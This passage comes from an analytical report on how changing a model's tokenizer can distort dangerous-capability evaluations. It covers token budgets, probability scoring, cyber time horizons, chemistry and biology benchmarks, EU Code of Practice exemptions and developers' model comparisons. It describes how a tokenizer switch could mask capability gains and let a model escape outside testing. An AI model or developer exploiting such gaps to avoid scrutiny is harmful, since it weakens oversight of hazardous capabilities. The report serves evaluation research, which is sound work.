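How much of the effect remains on a hazard test therefore depends on the test's format. If an evaluator scores WMDP by the probability of the next token, the model cannot rewrite anything, and the full effect of the split remains. The same model could be almost unaffected on a test that lets it reason as long as it needs.

The length of the string also matters. Caffeine's SMILES string has 28 characters, so a reasoning model can use very few tokens to write it out one character at a time and then count the nitrogen atoms. Writing out a 3,000-letter DNA sequence this way takes at least 3,000 tokens. A model that needs to go through the sequence several times could use up a small token budget before it reaches an answer.

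Rewriting also can't supply what a model didn't learn in training. Spelling out the starting materials of a chemical reaction might help a model read them, but the model would still need to have learned how they react.

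## How does a new tokenizer change the conditions of the test?

If a new tokenizer splits the same text into *r* times as many tokens as the old one, a budget of *B* tokens holds as much text as *B*/*r* tokens used to. Anthropic's upper figure for *r* with Opus 4.7 is 1.35. At that ratio, a budget of 1,000,000 tokens holds as much text as about 741,000 tokens did with Opus 4.6, a cut of 26%. An evaluator has to raise the budget by 35% to fit the same amount of text as before.

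A more compact tokenizer causes the opposite error. If *r* is 0.8, the same budget holds text that took 1,250,000 tokens with the old tokenizer. The new version then has 25% more room than the old one, and its score may rise for that reason alone.

The ratio between the two tokenizers' token counts depends on the text, so an evaluator should measure it by running saved transcripts of the test through both. Comparing how many tokens the two model versions use on a task doesn't isolate this ratio, because the versions also write different amounts. Opus 4.7, for example, thinks more at higher effort settings, although Anthropic reports that it uses tokens more efficiently overall on an internal coding test.

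### Limits that change

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines how scores on seven benchmarks depend on the token budget. The study was led from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The table converts some limits from AISI's work, assuming a ratio of 1.35.

| Limit | Tokens | Equivalent in old tokens |
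|---|---|---|
| AISI's budget per task in its narrow cyber suite | 2,500,000 | 1,852,000 |
| Smallest context window among the models tested | 200,000 | 148,000 |
| Length at which a summary replaces earlier steps | 130,000 | 96,000 |
| Reasoning per call to the model | 16,000 | 11,900 |

A context window is the most text a model can take in at once. If it holds less text, the software has to summarise earlier steps sooner, and the summary may omit a password or memory address the model found early on. A cap on output can cut an answer short. McFadyen and colleagues chose 16,000 reasoning tokens because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, reportedly peaks there. With a finer tokenizer, the same reasoning would take more tokens, so the peak would probably move.

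A cost limit also covers less text if the price per token stays the same, as it did between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Willison estimated from his token counts that Opus 4.7 would be around 40% more expensive. A time limit can also cover less text, because a model that produces the same number of tokens per second takes longer to write the same text. The new tokenizer doesn't directly affect a cap on the number of steps.

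In a long task, the effect also depends on how the evaluator counts tokens. A model usually rereads the transcript at every step, and *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of agents on open-ended problems, counts that input each time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, a budget of 2.5 million tokens lasts for about 50 steps. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 2,700 tokens per step, the budget lasts for about 43. The model processes 26% less text but takes only 14% fewer steps. Once summaries hold the transcript at a roughly constant number of tokens, the number of steps may hardly change, but the model sees less of its earlier work at each step.

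### Budgets for long tasks

A tokenizer change can affect AISI's main cyber trend. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to make the results comparable over time, but this limit allows the same amount of text only if the tokenizer stays the same.

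In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length, the time horizon, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend. It is unclear whether Mythos Preview has Anthropic's newer tokenizer. If it does, the fixed budget probably held less text than it did for earlier Claude models, which would make Mythos Preview's result too low. This difference therefore can't explain why Mythos Preview did so much better.

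AISI uses larger budgets elsewhere. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, each attempt at a capture-the-flag task could use up to 50 million tokens. For its cyber ranges, AISI set a limit of 100 million, but ran two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, only up to 10 million. These differences in budget are far larger than any plausible effect of a tokenizer.

METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons mainly for software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve that predicts a model's success on a task from the time a human expert needs for it, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. According to emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, a blog review of METR's original paper, the models had no time limit and a generous token limit. A tokenizer switch should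 matter less under those conditions, provided the token limit is still generous for the newest models.

Developers often don't publish a test's token budget, and without it a reader can't tell whether a new tokenizer made that budget effectively tighter. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks they studied, including developers' announcements, and 42 gave no token budget. Anthropic did give a budget of one million tokens per task for Mythos Preview on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work.

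### What a 26% cut could cost

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rise by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. Under that rule, the loss from a finer tokenizer is:

*loss = gain per doubling × log₂(r)*

For a ratio of 1.35, log₂(*r*) is 0.43, so the loss is a little less than half the gain from one doubling. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 per doubling, so the estimated loss is 2.3 points.

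The table shows the same calculation for the benchmarks in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment. Every value in the last column is an estimate, and none of these models was tested with two tokenizers.

| Test | Gain from a larger budget | Estimated loss from a 26% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, AISI's example | 25 points, 2 to 50 million tokens | 2.3 points |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 11.7 points, 1 to 10 million | 1.5 points |
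| TerminalBench | 1.3 points, 7.3 to 10 million | 1.2 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 points, 64,000 to 5 million | 0.8 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 0.3 points, 16 to 30 million | 0.1 points |
| HealthBench, medical advice | 0.3 points, 16,000 to 10 million | under 0.1 points |

The TerminalBench figure needs the least extrapolation, because the drop from 10 to 7.3 million tokens is a 27% cut. AISI's cyber example is hypothetical, but another of its results suggests a loss of similar size. About 8% of its cyber tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, which works out to 1.5 points for a 26% cut. McFadyen and colleagues' cyber suite has 71 tasks, so one task is worth 1.4 points. An evaluator would struggle to distinguish a loss this small from noise.

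The relative loss can still be large when the score is low. At the low end of AISI's example, a drop of 2.3 points would almost halve the success rate, from 5% to 2.7%. This matters if an evaluator is watching for the first signs of a dangerous skill.

Time horizons show the effect more clearly. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a recent model whose horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around four hours with 50 million. If the horizon follows a power law in the token budget between those points, a 26% cut in text would shorten it by about 16%. At AISI's earlier estimate that horizons double every 4.7 months, that is equivalent to losing a little over one month of progress. An evaluator who compared two models released a year apart, with the tokenizer change between them, would estimate a doubling time of about 5.2 months instead of 4.7. For comparison,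 leaving out any single model moved AISI's estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The cut in the effective token budget mainly affects the longest tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a human would need. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a tokenizer increased every count by 35%, the same work would take about 40 million. A token cap caused GPT-5.5's only failures on the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite. With 2.5 million tokens per task, it succeeded on every attempt at five of them, and without the cap it also solved the sixth every time.

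Newer models tend to gain more from additional tokens than older ones, so a smaller effective budget could lower their measured ability more. AISI found that its trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Most of that difference is unrelated to tokenizers, but it means an adjustment measured on an older model may be too small for a newer one.

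### Scoring by probability

Some multiple-choice tests, including WMDP, count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. If the options are longer than a single letter, the result can depend on how many tokens each option contains.

The probability of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Evaluators usually add logarithms instead:

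*total score = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)*

Every further token can only lower the total, so long options tend to lose. There are two common adjustments:

*score per token = total score / number of tokens*

*score per byte = total score / number of bytes*

Suppose a question about solvents has the options "ethanol" (seven bytes) and "isopropanol" (11 bytes). A model gives them total scores of −4.2 and −5.5. The old tokenizer splits each into two tokens, while the new one splits "isopropanol" into three. To isolate the scoring rule, assume the totals stay the same.

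| Scoring rule | Ethanol | Isopropanol | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −4.2 | −5.5 | ethanol |
| Per token, old tokenizer | −2.10 | −2.75 | ethanol |
| Per token, new tokenizer | −2.10 | −1.83 | isopropanol |
| Per byte, either tokenizer | −0.60 | −0.50 | isopropanol |

Under the per-token rule, the choice changes even though the model gives each answer the same probability as before. The per-byte rule avoids this, since the number of bytes in a word doesn't depend on the tokenizer. But it isn't necessarily more accurate. If ethanol is correct, the per-byte rule gives the wrong result with both tokenizers.

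WMDP avoids the length problem by comparing only the probabilities of the letters A to D. This requires each letter to be a single token and the evaluator to look up the right one. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for `A` and for ` A` with a leading space. If the model would continue with ` A` but the evaluation code looks up `A`, the code compares four very small probabilities that may be a poor measure of the model's answer. A tokenizer that treats spaces differently can introduce this error into code that worked for the previous version.

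### The French BabyLM experiment

A small experiment suggests how much answer tokens might matter. Wasserman and Beauchemin (*Right Tool, Right Job*, 2026) trained French models with 125 million parameters for BabyLM, a challenge to train language models on no more than 100 million words. They then varied the training text and the tokenizer to find out why a revised version had done badly.

The benchmark consists of five language-understanding tasks translated into French. Before each question, the prompt lists some French words with their English translations. The model's answer is the permitted answer token to which it assigns the highest probability. The first tokenizer had 50,000 entries and was trained on all the French training text. Its replacement had 16,000 entries and was trained on a smaller collection of child-directed and simple text.

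| Model | Tokenizer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50,000 | 51.0% |
| Original recipe, trained again | 50,000 | 46.1% |
| With added instruction data | 50,000 | 50.7% |
| With different Wikipedia text | 50,000 | 50.7% |
| Retrained recipe with the new tokenizer | 16,000 | 43.5% |
| Revised version, with all the changes | 16,000 | 43.3% |

The fair comparison for the model with the new tokenizer is the retrained model, which used the same recipe and scored 46.1%. The model with the new tokenizer scored 2.6 points lower, which is within the roughly five points that Wasserman and Beauchemin treat as noise on this benchmark. The original and retrained models differ by 4.9 points even though they have the same tokenizer, because the sentences were in a different order during training. The 2.6-point difference therefore doesn't support Wasserman and Beauchemin's conclusion that the tokenizer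 alone reproduced the whole fall from 51.0% to about 43%.

Each score comes from a single training run, and all the runs used the same random seed, 42. The paper repeats its main results with five seeds, but not this comparison, and it doesn't state how many questions the benchmark contains. Still, the two models with the new tokenizer have the two lowest scores of the six, which is some sign of an effect. If the tokenizer made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in 15.

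The explanation based on answer tokens is plausible but uncertain. On a set of yes-or-no questions where the correct answer was "oui" 62.2% of the time, the original version answered "oui" 66.6% of the time, while the revised version answered "non" 97.6% of the time. If a model always prefers the same word, its answers reveal little about what it knows. However, Wasserman and Beauchemin made this check on the revised version, which had also trained on new instruction data, and they don't report it for the model where only the tokenizer changed.

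They also tested the models on 1,761 pairs of French sentences, where the model should prefer the grammatical one. The retrained model scored 83.1%, and the model with the new tokenizer scored 82.7%. The new tokenizer therefore seems to have had little effect on grammar. This result fits equally well with the fall on the other benchmark coming mostly from the scoring or being noise.

A frontier model is much less likely to choose the same answer for nearly every question. The experiment mainly gives evaluators a reason to check for that pattern before interpreting a change in a WMDP score.

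### Which hazard tests are exposed

| Test format | Exposure to changed conditions | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Long cyber or research task with a token cap | high if many attempts reach the cap | multiply the cap by the measured ratio, or compare scores at equal amounts of text |
| Long files or logs near the context limit | high | convert the point at which summaries begin, if the window allows it |
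| Options compared by score per token | high | score per byte |
| Options compared by their letters, as in WMDP | low if the code looks up the right tokens | check the tokens and how often the model chooses each letter |
| Short written answer with a generous limit | very low | check that no answer reaches the limit |

For long tasks, a simple first check is to count the attempts that run out of tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether their answers were correct, 13.2% of attempts on TerminalBench ran out, compared with 5.0% or fewer on the other four benchmarks in the main experiment. If no attempt reaches the total token budget, converting that budget for the new tokenizer can't change the score, although limits on context or reasoning could still affect it.

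McFadyen and colleagues ran each attempt with a large budget and recorded when it first succeeded, which let them calculate the score for any smaller budget afterwards. With this method, an evaluator doesn't need to choose one correct budget in advance. They recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets. After a tokenizer change, an evaluator can do this by converting each version's token counts to bytes and plotting scores against bytes. If a developer hides the reasoning text, its ratio of bytes to tokens has to be estimated from similar visible text.

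If the ratio is constant, converting the counts moves the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape, just as *When Agents Slow Down* found for two ways of counting stored input. The conversion can't recover details that the model lost because a summary came too early. To correct for this loss, the evaluator has to run the task again with a converted limit.

To measure what an attacker could do with a given amount of money, the evaluator should keep the limit in dollars, because a finer tokenizer makes the same text more expensive at the same price per token. The evaluator should still use converted token budgets to compare ability.

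For probability-based tests, an evaluator can reorder the options and see whether the model keeps choosing the same answer or the same letter. Another useful check is to have the model write its answer, as long as the evaluator uses the same method for both versions. A written answer about a faulty laboratory protocol, for example, needs only a few sentences, so a limit of several thousand tokens would leave ample room with either tokenizer.

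## Is a gain from a new tokenizer a real gain in hazard, and what do developers report?

An evaluator should count a gain from a new tokenizer when judging how dangerous a released model is, because users get the added capability whatever its cause. But the gain does not belong in a measure of how fast dangerous knowledge in models is growing, because a new tokenizer can help a model read chemical strings without adding any knowledge of chemistry.

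Suppose a new tokenizer splits SMILES strings more favourably, and a model's success rate at planning chemical syntheses rises from 30% to 40% because it makes fewer mistakes, although it has learned no new chemistry. An attacker using the new model gets a workable plan more often, so for that attacker the gain is as real as a ten-point gain from better training data.

Some gains on a test would not help an attacker. If an item gives a solvent as a SMILES string but an attacker would type its name, a model that reads SMILES better will score higher without being more dangerous. A more compact tokenizer might also raise a score by fitting more text into the evaluator's token budget, but attackers set their own budgets. A gain adds to the hazard only if the new tokenizer helps with work that an attacker would need the model to do.

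### When a new tokenizer hides an ability

A bad split usually lowers the danger by less than it lowers the score, because users can often get around it without much skill. Putting commas in long numbers made GPT-3.5 far better at adding them. With a molecule or a gene sequence, a user can add spaces, try another valid SMILES string or give the compound's name. The user can also ask the model to spell out the string first or process it with a program.

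The following scores are invented:

| Version | Usual format | Best alternative format |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 52% |
| New | 44% | 58% |

An evaluator who tests only the usual format sees a fall of six points. A user who finds the better format has a model that is six points more capable than the old one was at its best. For the danger of the released model, the relevant figure is therefore:

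*score = highest score among the formats that a plausible attacker would try*

The highest of several scores is partly due to luck, so an evaluator should choose the format on one set of items and measure the score on another.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a set of commitments that developers can adopt to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Under Appendix 3.2, available in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, developers must minimise the risk of under-elicitation, which means measuring less than a model can do. They must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and prompt engineering is one of the suggested methods.

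Reformatting a chemical string is a simple kind of prompt engineering. A developer who tests a new version only in the format that suited the old tokenizer arguably falls short of this requirement.

Evaluations do sometimes under-elicit a model's abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in writing before it answers. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. But a model can also use this reasoning to rewrite a string that its tokenizer splits awkwardly, so a test without written reasoning is more sensitive to a tokenizer switch.

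### Fixed capability thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has one for AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Another threshold concerns novel weapons and more capable groups, and Anthropic revised it in version 3.3 in May 2026.

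Both thresholds in version 3.1 depend on what a model enables people to do, regardless of where the ability comes from. A model therefore crosses a threshold even if a new tokenizer provided the last improvement it needed. The EU Code similarly requires developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

The cause does matter in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model can meet this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI capabilities overall advanced twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and if automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling. It has to weigh automation against other explanations, such as more staff or more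 computing power.

A tokenizer designed by people would be one of the other explanations. If AI systems had designed it, the improvement would count towards automation. One tokenizer is unlikely to determine whether the threshold is met, because the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole and changing tokenizers should mainly affect how text is encoded.

Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It relies on analysis and argument instead, which leaves room to explain away a jump in a score. For the weapons thresholds, a tokenizer change is a good reason to dismiss a gain only if the gain is confined to items where the notation has nothing to do with a real attack.

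### Comparisons that can shorten testing

Comparing a new model with an earlier one can reduce the testing it has to undergo. The EU Code has a formal rule for this in Appendix 2. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if it meets these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially increase the risk.
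- The developer knows of no other difference that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to doubt that its risk is acceptable.

For that risk, the exemption means the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators before release and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office, the EU body that receives these reports.

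A tokenizer switch can undermine the benchmark condition. If a worse split hides most of a gain in knowledge, the remaining rise in the score could easily look negligible, and the model might then not get the outside testing that could have revealed the gain. The opposite error is less serious, because if a favourable split raises the score on notation that no attacker would use, the developer only does some unnecessary testing.

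Lightweight benchmarks are also the most likely to have this problem, because they often use multiple-choice questions without tools, which give a model little chance to rewrite the string.

The Code offers some protection, because a developer who uses the exemption must allow a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty, including measurement errors. The benchmarks must also meet the Code's general standard for evaluations, which includes internal validity. The glossary gives controlling for confounding variables as one way to demonstrate internal validity. A developer knows when it has changed its own tokenizer, so relying on equal scores across the change without checking would be hard to defend. But these provisions don't mention tokenizers, and the glossary offers its methods only as examples, so a developer could overlook the problem in good faith.

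Anthropic used to have a similar rule. According to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a model needed further testing only if it was "notably more capable" than its predecessor or had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. "Notably more capable" meant a gain on automated tests equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic ran automated tests voluntarily.

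Under a rule like that, an unfavourable tokenizer could have kept a model's measured gain below the fourfold threshold. This probably didn't happen with Opus 4.1, because a developer is unlikely to replace the tokenizer for such a small update.

### How Anthropic has compared recent models

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but its conclusions about new models still rely heavily on comparisons:

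| New model | Compared with | Same tokenizer? | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Opus 4 | probably | not notably more capable |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | no | not substantially different on key risks |
| Opus 4.8 | its most capable model | unclear | does not advance the frontier |
| Opus 5 | Fable 5 | unclear | not more capable overall |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | unclear | less capable on most tests |

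The conclusion about Opus 4.7 comes from the blogger thezvi's summary in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. The conclusions about Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for each model. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5 on its Transparency Hub, where it also says that Opus 5.5 doesn't reach the company's higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy.

Only the comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 definitely involves a tokenizer switch. Its result, "about the same", is also the type that needs the most care, because an evaluator would see it if the new tokenizer split text less well and this cancelled out a real gain. There is no evidence that this happened. Anthropic believes the new tokenizer helps the model, in which case the scores would overstate the growth in knowledge.

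Anthropic's second argument on biology, by thezvi's account, was that it was already comfortable with the biology risk of Mythos Preview, and that Opus 4.7 is weaker. A tokenizer effect is less likely to undermine a comparison with a much stronger model than one with a near equal. For example, a three-point effect could change which of two models scores higher if they are two points apart, but not if they are 20 points apart.

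thezvi also observes that Anthropic had still not added cyber attacks to its list of key risks. Cyber tests depend more on notation than most biology tests do, so the formal conclusion left out the area where a tokenizer effect would be most likely.

Some of Anthropic's biology tests do involve notation. The system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 include tests on RNA sequences and on the capsid, or outer shell, of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy. The two models share a tokenizer, so a tokenizer change can't explain a difference between their results on these tests. Opus 4.6 uses a different tokenizer, which could affect a comparison with either model.

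### Forecasts

Under the EU Code, developers also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. That would include disclosing any tokenizer switch in the data behind the estimate.

A gain from a new tokenizer could mislead a developer who wants to know when a version will reach 70% on a chemistry test. In an invented example, four successive versions score 30, 36, 42 and 54%. The fourth has a new tokenizer, which accounts for six of the 12 points it gained.

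| Forecast | Next version | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points per version from 54% | 66% | 78% | 90% | |
| 6 points per version from 54% | 60% | 66% | 72% | 78% |
| 6 points per version from 48% | 54% | 60% | 66% | 72% |

In the first row, the forecaster mistakes the whole jump for a new rate of progress and expects the second version to pass 70%. In the last row, the forecaster removes the tokenizer's six points and doesn't expect a version to pass 70% until the fourth. This is also wrong, because the model has kept those points and the next version will start from there. The middle row is the best forecast if growth continues as before, because it counts the tokenizer's contribution in the starting level but not in the rate of growth.

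A forecast of total capability over many years can reasonably include gains from new tokenizers, provided that improvements of all kinds keep arriving at a similar rate. Better data filters and new training methods also raise scores once, and forecasters don't remove each of them from a trend. But tokenizer switches are rare. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each made only a few, and a trend for one developer's models may rest on five or six scores, so a single switch can change the slope a lot. A claim that models are learning dangerous chemistry faster also needs evidence about chemistry, regardless of the trend in total capability.

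The assumption that the gain comes only once may also be wrong. If the new tokenizer makes chemistry easier to learn, later versions could learn more from each new chemistry text, and the slope would rise too. Kalamkar and colleagues' experiment with chemical tokens is compatible with this, but they trained only one generation of models. Comparing successive versions that share the new tokenizer would show whether growth has become faster.

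Developers have found it hard to forecast dangerous capability even without tokenizer changes. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included a safety buffer, meant to keep a model from reaching a dangerous level before the next round of tests. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not predict such buffers with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. A tokenizer switch may be an exception, because its effect arrives all at once with a new version.

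### What developers report about a switch

Anthropic introduced the Opus 4.7 tokenizer in the part of its announcement that advises customers on moving from Opus 4.6. It said the tokenizer improves how the model processes text and warned that token counts would rise, which may affect costs. The safety part of the announcement compares the two models on deception, cooperation with misuse and similar behaviour, but does not mention the tokenizer or that changing it may affect the comparison.

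This arrangement is understandable, since customers notice higher token counts first. But saying that the tokenizer improves how the model processes text is a claim about capability and, if true, it matters for any hazard test with a lot of notation.

Anthropic does disclose flaws in its comparisons when it knows about them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the company acknowledged that some test cases had been tailored to the weaknesses of Opus 4.6, which skewed that model's results. The comparison seems to concern honesty, not dangerous capability. A similar bias could arise on a hazard test if an evaluator chose items that the old version failed. The old tokenizer would have split some of those items badly, and a new version that splits them differently would tend to do better on them without knowing more.

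Readers also need to know the token budget to compare scores across a tokenizer change. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic corrected its description of one test, which had given a limit of one million tokens, to say that the budget was unlimited. A reader of the original description might have suspected that a finer tokenizer had lowered the model's score, but an unlimited budget rules that out.

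The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report with the EU Code's requirements on elicitation. For example, it records flexible token limits in cyber tests, and results based on five attempts per task in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both matter when the tokenizer changes. A flexible limit reduces the risk that an attempt is cut short because the new tokenizer splits text into more tokens, and success within five attempts is not comparable with success on the first.

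Regulators may receive more information than the public. The EU Code requires developers to send the AI Office a report with a high-level description of the model's architecture and training, including how these differ from the developer's other models. Developers must also explain how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how the scores compare across versions. They must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

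If a chemistry test contains SMILES strings, these samples will probably show it, and an official could ask the developer to run the samples through both tokenizers. But the Code doesn't list the tokenizer among the things a developer must describe, so the official would have to know to ask. The public receives at most a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed.

The Code also requires a developer to update its report after release if new developments suggest that its risk assessment is materially inaccurate. This would presumably apply if researchers found that adding spaces to a gene sequence brought out a dangerous ability that the original tests had missed.

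### The survey of papers on numerical reasoning

Academic researchers seldom report how models split numbers, even when they study arithmetic. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed papers from four major language-technology conferences whose titles contained words such as "math", "number" or "arithmetic", and removed irrelevant ones. They searched each of the remaining 120 for the word "token" and checked by hand whether the paper stated how the models split numbers.

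| What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|
| States how the models split numbers | 11 |
| Compares models that split numbers differently, without saying so | 83 |
| Tests only models that split numbers in one way, without explaining why | 20 |
| Uses models whose tokenizers are not public | 6 |

The 83 papers may still have reached correct conclusions. Baeumel and colleagues say that the effect may be very small in some of these comparisons and meaningful in others, and that they can't estimate which. They add that their title search and manual checks could have introduced errors. Their survey also doesn't cover hazard tests. But researchers who study arithmetic have more reason than most to think about how a model splits numbers, so there is little reason to expect better reporting from people who test for dangerous capability.

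Baeumel and colleagues propose that researchers report a model's tokenization as a standard property, alongside its architecture, number of parameters and training data. They also recommend comparing models, where possible, only with others that split the relevant text in the same way. The second proposal is harder to follow in hazard tests, because an evaluator has to test the newest version with whatever tokenizer it has.

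The first would take almost no work. Developers could state in a system card whether the new version uses the same tokenizer as the version it is compared with. If not, they could give the ratio of token counts on each hazard test and state whether the token budget changed. Anthropic could do all of this without publishing its vocabulary. This wouldn't show how much the tokenizer change affects a score, but readers would know which comparisons need a closer look.

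## How can evaluators separate a tokenizer effect from real growth?

Evaluators can only estimate how a new version would have scored with the old tokenizer. The table lists six methods, roughly in order of cost.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Same-tokenizer pairs | ordinary access to several versions | without the switch, scores would have grown as they did at neighbouring releases |
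| Difference of gains | ordinary access, items sorted by type | without the switch, both types of item would have gained equally |
| Matched-split rewrites | both tokenizers, or at least token counts | rewriting an item changes only its split |
| Code tools | tool use in both versions | a program does all the string handling, and both versions use it equally well |
| Other splits and transplants | open weights | the model can cope with splits it wasn't trained on |
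| Differential item functioning | many versions on each side of the switch | the switch leaves some items unaffected |

### Same-tokenizer pairs

The easiest check is to run the same test on several successive versions and compare the gain when the tokenizer changed with the gains between versions that kept the same tokenizer. Claude Opus changed tokenizers between 4.6 and 4.7, so the step from 4.7 to 4.8 can serve as a control. If scores on notation-heavy tasks also rise steeply from 4.7 to 4.8, a steep rise from 4.6 to 4.7 is not in itself a reason to suspect the tokenizer.

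In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) tested several models without tools on ChemIQ, a set of 816 short-answer questions that present molecules mainly as SMILES strings. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3-mini. Both use the o200k tokenizer, according to a copy of OpenAI's model list, Gemfury's *tiktoken / model.py*, which assigns it to every model whose name begins with "o3-".

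| Task | Questions | GPT-4o | o3-mini, low reasoning | o3-mini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the carbon atoms | 50 | 4% | 70% | 92% |
| Find the shortest path between two atoms | 54 | 11% | 41% | 89% |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 45 | 18% | 36% | 56% |
| Convert SMILES to a systematic name | 100 | 0% | 10% | 29% |
| All of ChemIQ | 816 | 7% | 27% | 57% |

The total score rose by 50 points although the tokenizer stayed the same. If OpenAI had changed the tokenizer between these two models, an evaluator could easily have attributed much of that gain to the change.

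Reasoning before the answer probably accounts for most of the difference. GPT-4o used two tokens per question on average to count carbon atoms, while o3-mini at its high setting used about 10,200. The score of a single model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also rose from 12.6% to 55.5% when Runcie and colleagues increased its thinking budget from 128 to 32,768 tokens.

Some of these gains may still come from handling awkward token splits better, because a reasoning model can spell out a molecule one atom at a time.

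DeepSeek V3 and R1 also share a tokenizer, and their ChemIQ results show how much scoring matters. V3 scored 7.0% and R1 scored 50.2%. But R1 often ignored the requested answer format, and it scored only 23.5% until the team wrote a program to extract its answers from the surrounding text. That change in scoring code raised R1's score by about 27 points, so an evaluator has to fix problems like this before looking for a tokenizer effect.

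The main weakness of the method is the small number of pairs. Suppose scores rose by 4, 9 and 6 points at three releases that kept the tokenizer, and by 12 points at the switch. Three gains are too few to estimate how much gains normally vary, so they can't show that 12 is unusually high. If gains follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the next gain runs from −6 to 19 points, which includes 12.

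### Comparing gains on two types of item

An evaluator can also compare items within one test. This requires sorting the items into notation-heavy and plain-language ones, ideally before seeing any results, and then calculating:

*difference of gains = gain on notation-heavy items − gain on plain-language items*

If notation-heavy items gained 15 points and plain-language items gained 5, the 10-point difference measures the effect of the new token splits only if both types would have gained equally without the tokenizer change.

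That assumption can fail badly. According to Runcie and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 61% and the reasoning model o1 scored 64% on ChemBench, a set of 2,634 chemistry questions, most of them multiple-choice. They also cite a study that found no difference between o1 and o3-mini on a subset of ChemBench. From GPT-4o to OpenAI's early reasoning models, scores therefore rose by about three points on ChemBench and by up to 50 on ChemIQ. An evaluator who used ChemBench as the plain-language test would calculate a difference of up to 47 points between the two gains, although all three models share a tokenizer. The tests also differ in format, and ChemBench contains some notation, but the example shows that skill with notation can grow much faster than general knowledge of a subject.

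One remedy is to measure how much the gains on the two types of item usually differ when the tokenizer stays the same. The evaluator calculates this difference for several pairs of models that share a tokenizer, then subtracts the average from the difference at the switch. Some of the data could come from *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025), which evaluated 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. The benchmarks cover cloning, which relies heavily on DNA sequences, as well as virology and biosecurity.

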